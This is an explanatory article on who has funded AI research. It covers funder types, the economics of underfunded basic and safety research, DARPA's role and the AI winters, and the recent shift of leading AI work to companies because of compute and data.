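# Who pays for AI research: government, company and philanthropic funding since the AI winters, and the institutes it built

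## The kinds of funder and what each one buys

Governments, companies, charitable foundations and private donors have all paid for artificial intelligence (AI) research, in proportions that have changed a good deal since the field began in the 1950s. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, provided most of the funding from the 1960s through the 1990s, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of public money in computing. Companies now pay for most AI research. A smaller body of research, on how AI might do serious harm and how to prevent it, grew largely through gifts from a few wealthy people.

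Funding for AI has risen unevenly. During periods called AI winters, both funding and interest in the field fell sharply. Historians usually count two, one in the mid-1970s and one from the late 1980s into the early 1990s. The dates are loose because funders cut their budgets at different times and research never stopped completely.

AI safety research studies how to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including systems more capable than today's. It includes making a model pursue the aims its developers intended, understanding what goes on inside it, and testing it for dangerous abilities before release. People define the field's boundaries differently, so estimates of its funding vary. Many of its donors worry about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. That definition includes a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow,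 even if nobody died, but not a war that killed hundreds of millions and left survivors able to rebuild.

### Five sources of money

The table gives the usual terms in the United States. Individual contracts vary, especially on ownership.

| Funder | Who decides | Over what period | What the funder expects | Who owns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission agency | A programme manager, with superiors' consent | Three to five years, with milestones | Progress towards something the agency needs | Usually the university or firm that did the work; the government keeps a right to use it |
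| Research council | Agency staff, on the advice of outside scientists | Often three to five years | Published findings and trained students | Usually the university, on similar terms |
| Company | Its managers | As long as they see a use for the work | Products, expertise or a lead over rivals | The company |
| Foundation | Trustees and staff | One to several years | Progress on the foundation's cause | Usually the recipient |
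| Individual donor | The donor, often with advisers | One gift at a time | Whatever the donor hopes for, often with little in writing | Usually the recipient |

A mission agency is a government body that funds research to serve its own task rather than science in general. DARPA, the most important of these in the history of AI, runs no laboratories. About 100 programme managers oversee a budget of roughly $3 billion a year, most of which goes out in contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021). A manager thinks up a programme, picks the people to carry it out and sets milestones in advance. If the work falls behind, the manager can end it and move the money elsewhere. Peer review, in which other scientists in the field judge a proposal, is optional. Managers typically serve less than five years, according to DARPA's *Program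 Managers* page.

This makes for quick decisions, but critics cited by the Congressional Research Service complain that high turnover leaves the agency with little institutional memory, so it pays for the same work twice. They also complain that managers who recruit their own successors keep the money inside one network. DARPA funds research as well as devices. In 2021, 15% of its funding went to basic research, done to understand something, and 39% to applied research, done to build something for a stated use. Most of the rest went to developing technology further.

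A research council funds science in general and leaves much of the choosing to scientists. The American example is the National Science Foundation (NSF). Researchers propose the questions they want to study. NSF staff, who mostly inherit existing programmes, must send the proposals to review panels and choose largely by the panels' rankings. NSF says it considers reviewers' opinions "along with other factors", such as the balance of its portfolio.

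That room for discretion has lately become a political matter, because choice by peer review is a custom that lasts only while officials keep to it. NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a memo to staff after a 43-day government shutdown, cut the minimum number of reviews from three to two, let an NSF employee write one of them if outside reviews fell through, and allowed awards without a panel discussion. Vergano's *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the White House published draft rules that would give political appointees the final say on grants and make peer review advisory. Van Deelen's *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (2026) reported that in November NSF dropped its plan to follow the proposal, though only for now. By then the government had ended many NSF grants early.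 FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) traced the start of those terminations to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office.

The distinction between mission agencies and research councils is also not sharp. The National Institutes of Health have a health mission, but they have long chosen projects by peer review, as a research council does. They and NSF held the largest shares of the federal budget for AI research in 2022, which came to more than $1.8 billion across eighteen agencies, according to *The US university-industry link in the R&D of AI* (Borsato and Llerena, 2024).

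A company's managers can start or stop a project without outside approval. IBM helped to launch AI in the 1950s and hired some of its pioneers, but around 1960 an internal report strongly opposed broad support for the subject, and the company became less interested. A company normally owns what its employees discover and may publish it, patent it or keep it secret. Borsato and Llerena cite studies in which university researchers write most papers on AI while large companies hold most of the patents.

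Foundations have funded AI research from the beginning. In 1955 four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, now regarded as the start of the field. The foundation's Robert Morison was sceptical. He pressed them to invite a wider range of people and made other suggestions, and the foundation then granted $7,500, mainly for the academics' summer salaries. Companies paid their own employees who took part. The National Research Council notes that the project received no government money. The grant gave the foundation some influence over who was invited, but no rights in the results.

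An individual donor doesn't need a board's consent, so they can decide to give quickly and stop just as quickly if they lose money or interest. Large donors usually rely on a grantmaker, an organisation that chooses which people and projects to fund. Some first put the money into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which they recommend grants later. US law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, but sets no such minimum for donor-advised funds.

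### Why companies do too little basic research

The economists Richard Nelson, in 1959, and Kenneth Arrow, in 1962, worked out the standard case for funding science from outside the market. Both had ties to the RAND Corporation, a think tank that began with Air Force money. They argued that a firm bears the whole cost of its research but shares the benefit with others. Economists call the part of the benefit that goes to others a spillover. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998), spillovers raise the return to society without raising the return to the firm.

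In an invented example, a company could spend $10 million to find out why a common way of training AI models makes them fail on unfamiliar data. The answer would be worth $6 million to the company, through better products, and $34 million to rivals, hospitals and university groups who read the paper. After the cost of the study, society would gain $30 million, but the company would lose $4 million, so it would not fund the work. It would spend the same $10 million on a new feature that earned it $13 million and was worth $2 million to everyone else, although society would gain only $5 million.

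A government could pay for the study, or give the company a little over $4 million to make it worthwhile. The company could also patent the result and charge for it. If that raised the company's share of the value to $12 million, the study would go ahead, but some of the people who could have used the result would not pay for it, and the study's total value would drop to perhaps $20 million.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, showed why this trade-off is hard to escape. Knowledge costs little to pass on, so society benefits most when its price is close to zero, but at that price nobody earns anything by producing it. It is also hard to sell, because a buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay. Research is also risky, and insuring it against failure would weaken the incentive to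 succeed. A large corporation can spread the risk imperfectly by running many small projects.

These problems are worst for basic research, whose main use is as an input to other research. Arrow concluded that the government, or "some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria", would have to finance it. That description could include foundations and donors. He gave little guidance on how much they should spend, beyond suggesting a look at the returns on past research.

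The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, disputes the older argument of Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, that government money leads to science, science to technology and technology to growth. Cato argues that the evidence did not support that chain in 1945. This challenges Bush's history more than Arrow's logic, but it is a fair reminder that a shortfall in private research does not prove that a given public programme will fill it well. The simple argument also leaves out a reason for firms to pay for basic research, which is that they need their own researchers to understand what others publish.

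In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson stood by most of his early paper but had given up the idea that basic research proceeds without any practical use in view. Much of it starts from a practical puzzle, and he named computer science among the fields where this is common. In such a field, a company may well pay for deep research if the puzzle is close enough to something it sells.

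### Why the gap is wider for safety

If the invented $10 million study instead showed how to stop AI models from helping fraudsters, the result would again be worth $40 million, but $32 million of that would be money that strangers would otherwise have lost to fraud. All AI companies' customers together would pay at most $8 million for the improvement. In the earlier case, a perfect patent would have solved the company's problem, because everyone who gained was using the result and could in principle have paid for it. Here, a perfect patent would still leave the company $2 million short, because most of those who gain never buy anything from an AI company and don't know they have gained.

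The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same argument about sexual images that people create of others without consent, where the harm falls on the victims. Exploratory safety research also has the usual problem that the expense comes at the start and rivals can use the findings. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore treats public grants as essential, but suggests that compulsory insurance for AI companies could also push the companies or their insurers to fund research jointly.

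Some safety work does pay, because customers dislike chatbots that insult them or invent legal advice. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The agencies bear the cost of its mistakes, and competition generally drives them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. The supplier gains from safety only through the fees it negotiates, which do not capture the full benefit, so it may spend too little. Tsoy's analysis covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes.

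The incentives get worse when the risk is a catastrophe. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled firms racing to be first to build AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental work. As more firms enter, each puts a smaller share of its resources into safety, according to Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A firm would suffer just as much from a disaster if it dropped out, so it may keep racing even when it expects the race to do more harm than good. This result depends on the model's assumptions, including a very large prize for coming first. Companies that care about more than profit could behave better than the model predicts.

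In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) found that spending at least 1% of gross domestic product (GDP) a year was justified in most of the cases he considered, even with no weight on future generations. For the United States that is more than $310 billion. He started from the $10 million that US agencies commonly use as the value of preventing one death. At that rate, escaping a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that across 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, the best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP. In about a third of them it was zero, either because the risk was negligible or because spending would not have reduced it. These figures cover every way of reducing the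 risk, not only research. They are stronger evidence that the right amount could be very large than they are for any particular amount.

Safety of this kind is close to what economists call a public good, which *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* defines as something available to all that one person can use without leaving less for others. Its benefits also cross borders. Each government therefore has some reason to let others pay, much as each company does, even though governments seem the natural funders of such a widely shared benefit. A donor who cares about people everywhere doesn't have this reason to hold back.

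### Four sums that are easy to confuse

Capital raised is money investors put into a company, usually in return for shares. The company may spend it over several years, not only on research but also on data centres, salaries and advertising. Research spending is what an organisation spends on research in a given year. Money pledged is money someone has promised to give, often with no date and no legal obligation. Grants paid are money that has reached the recipients.

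Suppose an AI company raises $5 billion and one of its founders pledges to give away $1 billion. In the first year she moves shares worth $200 million into a donor-advised fund. The fund awards a safety institute $30 million over three years, of which $10 million arrives by December, and the institute spends $7 million of it on research. A journalist could truthfully report any of these six figures as money for AI. Only the $7 million has paid for research so far, and adding the pledge, the transfer and the grant together would count some of the same dollars three times.

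Government figures have similar problems. Congress appropriates money, an agency commits it to particular projects, and the researchers draw it down later. These steps can be far apart. Under the 2025 NSF memo, staff had to commit as much of the year's appropriation as they could by the following 30 September, while they still had a backlog of unreviewed proposals. If an agency ends a grant early, the researcher never receives the full sum announced. Inflation also matters over longer periods. DARPA's budget rose by 54% between 1996 and 2021, from $2.27 billion to $3.50 billion, but fell by 2.4% in constant dollars.

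## How government money built AI research and how it was withdrawn

The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which paid for five weeks. The organisers had asked for $13,500 and two months, but the foundation's Robert Morison would make only "a modest gamble", according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. The grant was the high point of the foundation's support for computer science, because the armed forces and companies soon drove the field.

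Two companies gave the organisers credibility. Claude Shannon of AT&T's Bell Laboratories had published two articles on chess-playing computers in 1950, and in 1953 he brought the young mathematicians John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky to work with him. The National Research Council doubts that the foundation would have given McCarthy the same attention without Shannon. The fourth organiser, Nathaniel Rochester, was the chief designer of IBM's 701 computer. After the workshop, IBM took McCarthy into its laboratories.

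Dartmouth had no government grant, but some of the research discussed there was government-funded. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon reported on the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in logic and which many people regard as the first successful AI program. The Air Force had paid for almost all of their work on the program through the RAND Corporation.

Funding stayed small for several years. McCarthy and Minsky started an AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1957, after a verbal agreement with the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory. He gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine, and they agreed to supervise some of his six mathematics students. The Air Force and the Office of Naval Research paid for most of Simon and Newell's work at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, later Carnegie Mellon University.

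### DARPA's favoured laboratories

In 1962 DARPA, then called ARPA, opened a computing office, the Information Processing Techniques Office. President Kennedy had asked for better command-and-control systems, which commanders use to follow events and give orders. The office's first head, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, argued that AI would be a key to building them. He defined AI broadly, from theorem proving to graphics, and for the next 10 to 15 years McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could do their research with almost no concern for immediate applications.

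According to the National Research Council, a programme manager with a good idea had to convince only two people, the head of DARPA's computing office and the agency's director. No outside scientists reviewed the proposal. Contracts ran for several years, so a doctoral student could count on being paid until the thesis was finished. Robert Taylor, who ran the office from 1966, funded teams and could not remember ever funding one person's work. Unlike NSF, the office had no duty to spread the money around the country. Each head of the office could choose his successor, which kept Licklider's vision in place through the 1960s. The office's budget grew from $9 million in 1962 to $23 million in 1970.

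Project MAC, which began at MIT in 1963, shows how loose the terms of government funding were. DARPA justified it to the military as command and control, but it mainly worked on time-sharing, which lets many people use one large computer at once. Its AI researchers, who had been glad to get a keypunch six years earlier, received about a third of the project's $2.3 million annual budget, or some $770,000 a year, with few specific objectives.

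Stanford became the third centre after McCarthy moved there in 1963. In 1965 DARPA increased Stanford's allocation, which paid for better computers and five large team projects. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a separate organisation, joined the group in 1966 and built a mobile robot called Shakey. The project required basic research on planning, language and vision. Newell said in 1984 that support of this kind "had not been in our wildest imaginings".

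DARPA created a second tier of universities, including Massachusetts, Texas and Illinois, that received less money. Students who trained at the leading centres could seldom continue the same research elsewhere because the funding wasn't there, but they took their tools and methods with them, which spread the work faster than DARPA may have intended. The field was also vulnerable to changes of personnel. One office paid for most of it, based on personal trust, so a new director could change the terms for every leading laboratory at once.

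### Machine translation, 1966

The first large withdrawal of funding was in machine translation, outside these laboratories. The Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and NSF had supported it for about a decade, largely because they hoped to read Russian documents quickly. In October 1963 the director of NSF, acting for all three agencies, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories.

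ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) accepted two grounds for spending public money on research on automatic language processing. The work could be intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to an agency's mission, or it could promise early savings, much better performance or a solution to an operational need. The committee found that the agencies had funded most of the work for practical reasons, so it studied the whole market for translation.

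The translation market had little need for machines. The US Employment Service in Washington had about 500 translators registered for work and no requests for a full-time translator. In a sample of 3,000 papers listed in *Physics Abstracts*, 76% were in English. A scientist could learn to read Russian in their own field in 200 hours or less. The committee also found that nobody had yet produced a machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and it saw no immediate prospect of one.

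This was a good argument against buying machine translation in 1966, but a weak one against studying language with computers. In July 1966 the chairman of the academy's science policy committee forwarded a statement from Pierce, because people feared that the report, read alone, would end support for computational linguistics as well. Pierce proposed spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year, preferably from NSF, on research at four or five centres. The fear was reasonable because, as Hutchins (1996) points out in a history of the report, most funded research on language processing at the time was on full-scale machine translation.

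Machine translation research shrank sharply but did not stop. A news report in *Science* by Nelson (1967; not the economist of the same name) found only a few American institutions still working on it, including the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA. The translation company Pangeanic adds Wayne State University. NSF gave it no further attention until it co-sponsored a conference in 1985, according to The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected*.

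The funding agencies asked for the review themselves. It answered a question about the cost of translation, but a whole branch of research suffered as a result. *AI winter*, a Wikipedia article archived in 2014, gives the popular account, in which the National Research Council formed the committee because it was worried about slow progress, then ended all support after spending some $20 million.

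### The Mansfield Amendment, 1969

During the Vietnam War, many Americans worried about the military's influence over university science. In November 1969, Congress barred the Defense Department from paying for any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The rule was not a response to the results of AI research. It became known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield, and many histories give it as the reason DARPA stopped funding AI freely.

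Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to find out what the rule had done. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (1970) is the best evidence of the rule's immediate effect. The Army, Navy and Air Force reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434. Of these, 220 had a total of $8.8 million from the 1970 budget, about 2% of that year's research funds. The full loss was larger, because the services paid for projects in instalments and would probably have continued many of them.

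The Pentagon gave its reviewers no criteria, so the results depended on the reviewer. The Navy's first two levels of reviewers rejected only five of 200 physics projects, but its final list had 47. The Navy also ended a 14-year study of how to prevent tooth decay, reasoning that most sailors did not serve long enough for it to matter.

DARPA disqualified no projects under the law. GAO thought the agency had read the law broadly, and questioned several of its behavioural science projects. One of these, at nearly $9.6 million, would develop computer tools for behavioural scientists in general, which looked more like NSF's job. DARPA's director told Congress that he and his deputy had already reviewed every project for military value in late 1967 and early 1968. For his agency, the law mainly added a written statement of each project's relevance.

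The amendment therefore cannot have cut AI research at DARPA directly. It may have discouraged researchers from proposing some projects, which GAO's count of rejections would not include. Some programme managers expected that they would only have to rewrite their project descriptions, and the National Research Council thinks they were often right. The law was short-lived, but in the council's view it and the mood behind it made research agencies look for quicker results.

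A change inside DARPA had a similar effect. Lawrence Roberts, who took over the computing office in 1969, gave AI a formal programme with its own line in the budget. The office then had to defend AI by name to the Pentagon, the White House and Congress, and researchers had to submit more interim reports and show more tangible results. But according to the National Research Council, funding for Carnegie, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much".

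DARPA's computing office once classed all its computer research as basic, but by the early 1970s more than half its budget went to what the Pentagon calls exploratory development, which is closer to practical use. Exploratory development also accounted for most of the office's growth after 1971. NSF took over some of the basic work. Its computing office raised spending on basic research from $4.1 million in 1971 to $9 million in 1973, though this did not fully replace what the military had cut. The Defense Department's support for mathematics and computer science as a whole fell to a two-decade low in 1975, after the Vietnam War squeezed research budgets.

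### The Lighthill report, 1973

Britain's science research council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no expertise in AI, to survey the field. His 1973 report was sceptical of almost all AI research and especially harsh on robotics. He suggested that modelling in older disciplines deserved the credit for AI researchers' successes.

Lighthill also objected that many of the field's methods would work only on toy problems, because of the combinatorial explosion. If a program must choose among ten options at each step, a five-step plan has 100,000 possible combinations and a ten-step plan has 10 billion. McCarthy, who debated him on BBC television, later wrote that AI researchers had recognised this problem from the beginning, which fairly answered the charge of ignorance but left the problem unsolved.

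The report probably had severe consequences in Britain, but their size is uncertain. According to *AI winter*, it led to the "complete dismantling" of AI research in England, yet work continued at Essex and Sussex, as well as at Edinburgh in Scotland. The article dates the revival to 1983 but gives no figures for the cut.

The effect of Lighthill's report in the United States is disputed. The Defense Department set up a panel, the American Study Group, which included leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions. Its findings reached George Heilmeier, a former industrial research manager who became DARPA's director in 1975 and wanted useful applications. DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI in particular. The sociologist James Fleck thought that Lighthill's report and the panel's had caused this shift towards military missions, but Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's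 computing office, said that Lighthill's "didn't affect this country".

The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled people at DARPA talking of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting their $2 million-a-year contracts "to almost nothing". He blamed his colleagues, who had promised too much in one proposal and felt unable to promise less in the next. His account is hard to reconcile with the National Research Council's finding that money for the three main university centres held up. The council may have meant the years just after 1969, or DARPA may have cut particular projects while continuing to fund the laboratories. Without yearly totals for AI funding in the 1970s, the common claim that American funding collapsed in 1974 remains unproved.

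### The speech programme, 1971 to 1976

John Pierce, the chairman of ALPAC, was a powerful opponent of computer speech recognition. In 1969 he published a letter attacking the "mad scientist and untrustworthy engineers" who thought a flexible system for continuous speech was possible. Roberts went ahead with speech recognition research in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee that Pierce also chaired.

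Roberts wanted a computer that would understand 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, including Newell and Licklider, proposed an easier goal of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken by a few people in a quiet room. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to the Speech Understanding Research programme and intended to follow it with five more years of funding.

At the end of the five years, the contractors demonstrated their systems. Carnegie's Harpy came closest to meeting the targets and may have exceeded them. But DARPA and the researchers had not settled all the details of the tests beforehand, and they disagreed about how to judge the results. Some of DARPA's managers thought the programme had failed, and the agency did not fund the second five years. Licklider believed that the programme had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable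 device".

According to *AI winter*, DARPA felt that researchers had duped it and cancelled a $3 million-a-year grant in 1974. According to the National Research Council, the programme ran for the five years planned, but the researchers lost the extension they had hoped for, which would have been worth another $15 million at the same rate. That was a serious loss, but DARPA did not break its promise to fund the project by declining to renew it.

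The programme's most valuable idea came from outside mainstream AI. At Carnegie, James Baker used hidden Markov models, a statistical method, to estimate which sequence of words had most probably produced the recorded sounds. His program used no rules of English grammar. He and his wife Janet took the approach to IBM and later founded Dragon Systems, which in 1997 released a program that transcribed ordinary continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

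DARPA resumed funding speech research on a large scale in 1984, and this time its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. Annual evaluations drew in companies and foreign universities, and participants quickly adopted whatever worked best. Critics thought this also narrowed the range of methods people tried.

### The boom of the 1980s

The second cycle of government funding began with fear of Japan. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside $850 million for its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could hold conversations, translate languages and interpret pictures. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which had £350 million for computing research, including AI. Alvey lost the funding for its second phase, and by 1991 the Japanese project had not met its goals, according to *AI winter*.

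DARPA responded with the Strategic Computing Program, also announced in 1983. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, argued that national security depended on a strong American computer industry. The programme covered chips and supercomputers as well as AI. The National Research Council gives its planned cost as $600 million in one chapter and $1 billion over ten years in another. Its three showpiece projects were an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving vehicle for rough ground, and a system to help naval commanders in battle. Unlike the university programmes of the 1960s, it had a timetable for breakthroughs, and about half the money went to industry. Most of the main contractors for software and AI were established defence firms.

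The table shows total US government spending on AI research, in millions of dollars. The figures come from the National Research Council, except for the last column, which is calculated from the Council's totals with and without the programme.

| Year | Basic | Applied | Total | Applied share | Of which Strategic Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 44.1 | 61.5 | 105.6 | 58% | 49 |
| 1985 | 63.1 | 94 | 157.1 | 60% | 63 |
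| 1986 | 81.5 | 170.5 | 252 | 68% | 116 |
| 1987 | 85.5 | 171.5 | 257 | 67% | 92 |
| 1988 | 86 | 188 | 274 | 69% | 115 |

Total spending grew to about two and a half times its 1984 level. Spending on basic research nearly doubled, so applied work did not grow at its expense. But applied work did take a larger share of the total, and Strategic Computing was only part of the reason. Outside that programme, the applied share rose from 22% to 46%. These figures should be read with some caution, because officials decide what to call basic and the choice can be political. Still, researchers noticed the change, and some called the 1980s "years of distraction" because demonstrations had tied them to overly concrete promises.

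### How the boom ended

Much of the excitement was about expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. They had grown out of long-term public funding. In 1965 researchers at Stanford began DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements. It took almost ten years to develop, with money first from NASA and then also from DARPA. By 1985 companies around the world were spending more than $1 billion a year on AI, according to *AI winter*. That was over six times the US government's budget for AI research, though companies spent much of the money on putting systems to use rather than on research.

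The term "AI winter" first appeared in 1984, at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Minsky and Roger Schank, another leading researcher, warned businesses there that enthusiasm for AI had got out of control and that disappointment would follow.

The makers of LISP machines were the first to suffer. These expensive computers were designed to run LISP, the programming language that McCarthy had created and most AI researchers used. Around 1987, buyers found that ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems could do the same work for less. *AI winter* puts the value of the industry that disappeared at half a billion dollars.

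The LISP machine companies failed mainly because of competition from workstations, which DARPA-funded research had also helped to create. Sun's first workstation came out of a DARPA-funded project at Stanford, and universities spending DARPA money accounted for 80% of the company's first-year sales, according to the National Research Council.

Expert systems were expensive to keep up to date, and a small change in knowledge or working practice could make one useless. Contractors on Strategic Computing also missed their milestones, either because the AI did not work well enough or because they could not fit it into larger systems.

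Jack Schwartz, who took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming". Strategic Computing's spending on AI fell by about a fifth that year and recovered the next. DARPA's total for AI, both basic and applied, was $179 million in 1986, $179.5 million in 1987 and $187 million in 1988. These federal figures show a milder change, at least at first, than the usual account, in which Schwartz cut AI "deeply and brutally". He may have ended particular projects within a steady budget, or the main cuts may have come after 1988, when the figures stop.

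The evidence of a decline is better for the 1990s. DARPA's budget for information sciences fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, a drop of 37% before adjusting for inflation. This budget paid for basic research in several areas of computing, so AI's share of the cut is unknown. In 1995 DARPA was also spending roughly $60 million on an applied programme for intelligent systems and software. Researchers who wanted to study learning or reasoning for its own sake may therefore have had more trouble getting funded than those whose work could help commanders make decisions under pressure.

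### Why the winters happened

The standard explanation, that researchers promised too much, failed to deliver and lost their funders' trust, fits some episodes better than others. It fits Moravec's memories and the missed milestones of Strategic Computing. But ALPAC was comparing machines with human translators, who were cheap and plentiful. Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment because of the Vietnam War, and cheaper computers would have ruined the LISP machine companies even if expert systems had worked perfectly.

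Some areas lost more than others. American machine translation and British AI seem to have lost most of their support, and SRI lost money for robots. In 1969, Minsky and his MIT colleague Seymour Papert published a book on the limits of the perceptron, an early type of neural network, in which simple connected units learn from examples. After that, researchers found it hard to get major funding for neural network projects until the mid-1980s. DARPA's main university laboratories apparently lost little money, though they did lose some of their freedom.

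In the United States, the surviving figures for the 1980s show money moving from open-ended research towards products and weapons, with total spending still rising a year after the LISP market collapsed. The federal figures are too patchy to rule out a deep cut in the mid-1970s or around 1990, but they make it unlikely that the field ever came close to losing all its public support. The US figures therefore provide little evidence for the common claim that the AI winters prove funding for the whole field can vanish when expectations fail.

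### The case for patient public money

The National Research Council concluded from this record that the government had been right to keep funding research that was far from practical use. IBM and AT&T both started small AI programmes in the 1950s, then scaled them back when it became clear that fundamental research might produce nothing to sell for more than a decade. Government agencies also cut funding for some subjects, but they kept funding the field as a whole. Since 1973 they had provided roughly 70% of all money for university research in computer science.

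The council also recommended keeping several funding agencies with different tastes. Its clearest example was the relational database, which stores information in linked tables. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research turned down Michael Stonebraker, a Berkeley researcher who wanted to build one. NSF funded the work instead, along with an Air Force research office and a Navy electronics command, and relational databases became a dominant technology. If a field depends on one funder, a project that funder rejects has no second chance. The council wanted managers to be free to change a project midway, since researchers often achieve something other than what they set out to do.

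One reason to discount the council's enthusiasm is that it worked from selected cases, most of them successes. Its chapter on AI also relied largely on published accounts and on interviews with the leaders of AI research centres, who had received much of the money. The council called the returns "clearly enormous" but admitted that they were difficult to measure. A former head of DARPA made the boldest claim, that a single system used to plan the movement of troops and equipment in the 1990–91 Gulf conflict had repaid everything the agency had ever spent on AI. None of this evidence shows what the same money would have achieved in another field.

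There is much better evidence for the narrower claim that some useful technologies need support for longer than most companies will give it. Speech recognition took more than 20 years to go from DARPA's first large programme to a popular product. But DARPA did not fund the research throughout. IBM was among the companies that kept it going between the end of that programme and DARPA's return in 1984.

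## How companies came to do most leading AI research

IBM and AT&T had scaled back their early AI research, but in 2025 companies produced most of the year's notable AI models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, counts 95 such models. Companies alone produced 87 of them (91.6%), universities alone one, companies and universities together five, and other organisations two. The previous edition put the companies' share for 2024 at about 90%.

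Which models count as "notable" is partly a matter of judgement. Epoch AI, a research group, compiles the list by hand and chooses models that advanced the state of the art, were historically important or attracted many citations. Advancing the state of the art now takes a lot of computing power, so the list favours organisations that can afford it. It is a better guide to who builds the leading models than to who does most AI research.

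The standard account of the shift is *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, an article that Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published in *Science* in 2023. They argued that companies had gained control of the computing power (compute), data and trained people that modern AI research needs. To measure the results, they counted company authors at leading conferences, traced who built the largest models, and checked who held the record on 20 standard tests of AI performance. The table compares their figures with the latest ones from Stanford HAI.

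| Measure | Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| New North American AI PhDs who joined companies | 21% in 2004, almost 70% in 2020 | 65% in 2024 |
| Leading models built by companies | 11% of the largest in 2010, 96% in 2021 | 91.6% of notable models in 2025 |
| Papers | 22% at leading conferences had a company author in 2000, 38% in 2020 | Companies produced 11.5% of all AI papers in 2024 |
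| Average size of company models relative to university models | 29 times as large in 2021 | None, because leading companies no longer publish sizes |

Only the PhD figures are close to a continuous series. The largest models are not the same group as the notable ones, and leading conferences publish a small, selective share of all research.

### Compute

The change began with deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large numbers of examples. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used it to build AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals. Deep learning generally improved with more examples and bigger networks, so organisations that already had data and computers could use them to build better AI. Google hired all three the following year.

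Large internet companies already ran data centres for their other products. They could also build the AI they developed into those products, which spread the cost over a huge number of customers. To take invented figures, a company with a billion users that spends $100 million training a model spends ten cents per user, whereas a university would have to raise the full amount in grants.

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson measured the gap in compute indirectly, by comparing the numbers of parameters in models that classify images. Parameters are the values a model learns in training, and models with more of them usually need more compute. The 29-fold difference they found is therefore an estimate for one branch of AI, and a few very large models could have raised the companies' average.

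In recent years, Canada's national research computing service could meet only a fifth of academic demand for its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most widely used for AI. That demand had grown 25-fold since 2013. This suggests that limited access to computing power explained part of the difference, though some of it could have arisen because academics preferred to work on small models.

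The gap has almost certainly widened, though nobody can repeat the original measurement. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the sizes of several of their largest models, and one purely academic model in a year is too few for an average. Outsiders can still estimate training compute, and by those estimates the largest models come from companies. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. A university that bought a cluster of chips in 2022 and never added to it would have had about one thirty-sixth of its original share of that capacity three years later.

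Carbon emissions roughly show how much the scale of training has grown. Training AlexNet released the equivalent of about 0.01 tons of carbon dioxide, and training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, released an estimated 72,816 tons. Emissions rose even though the leading chips became about ten times more efficient over the past decade.

### Data

Internet companies collect data through their normal business. In 2020, for example, people sent about 100 billion WhatsApp messages a day. Search engines and online shops also record which results people click on and what they buy. Before deep learning, researchers had more of this data than they could use well. Afterwards it became a research asset that cost companies little extra to gather and that universities could not reproduce.

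Companies' data gave them less of an advantage in language models, which learn largely from text on the public web. A university could download many of the same pages, but it seldom had enough compute to train a large model on them. Epoch AI has projected that developers could use up the supply of public text between 2026 and 2032. Companies have started to pay for more text, and in May 2025 Amazon agreed to license articles from the *New York Times* for training. If more good data has to be bought, richer organisations will gain a further advantage.

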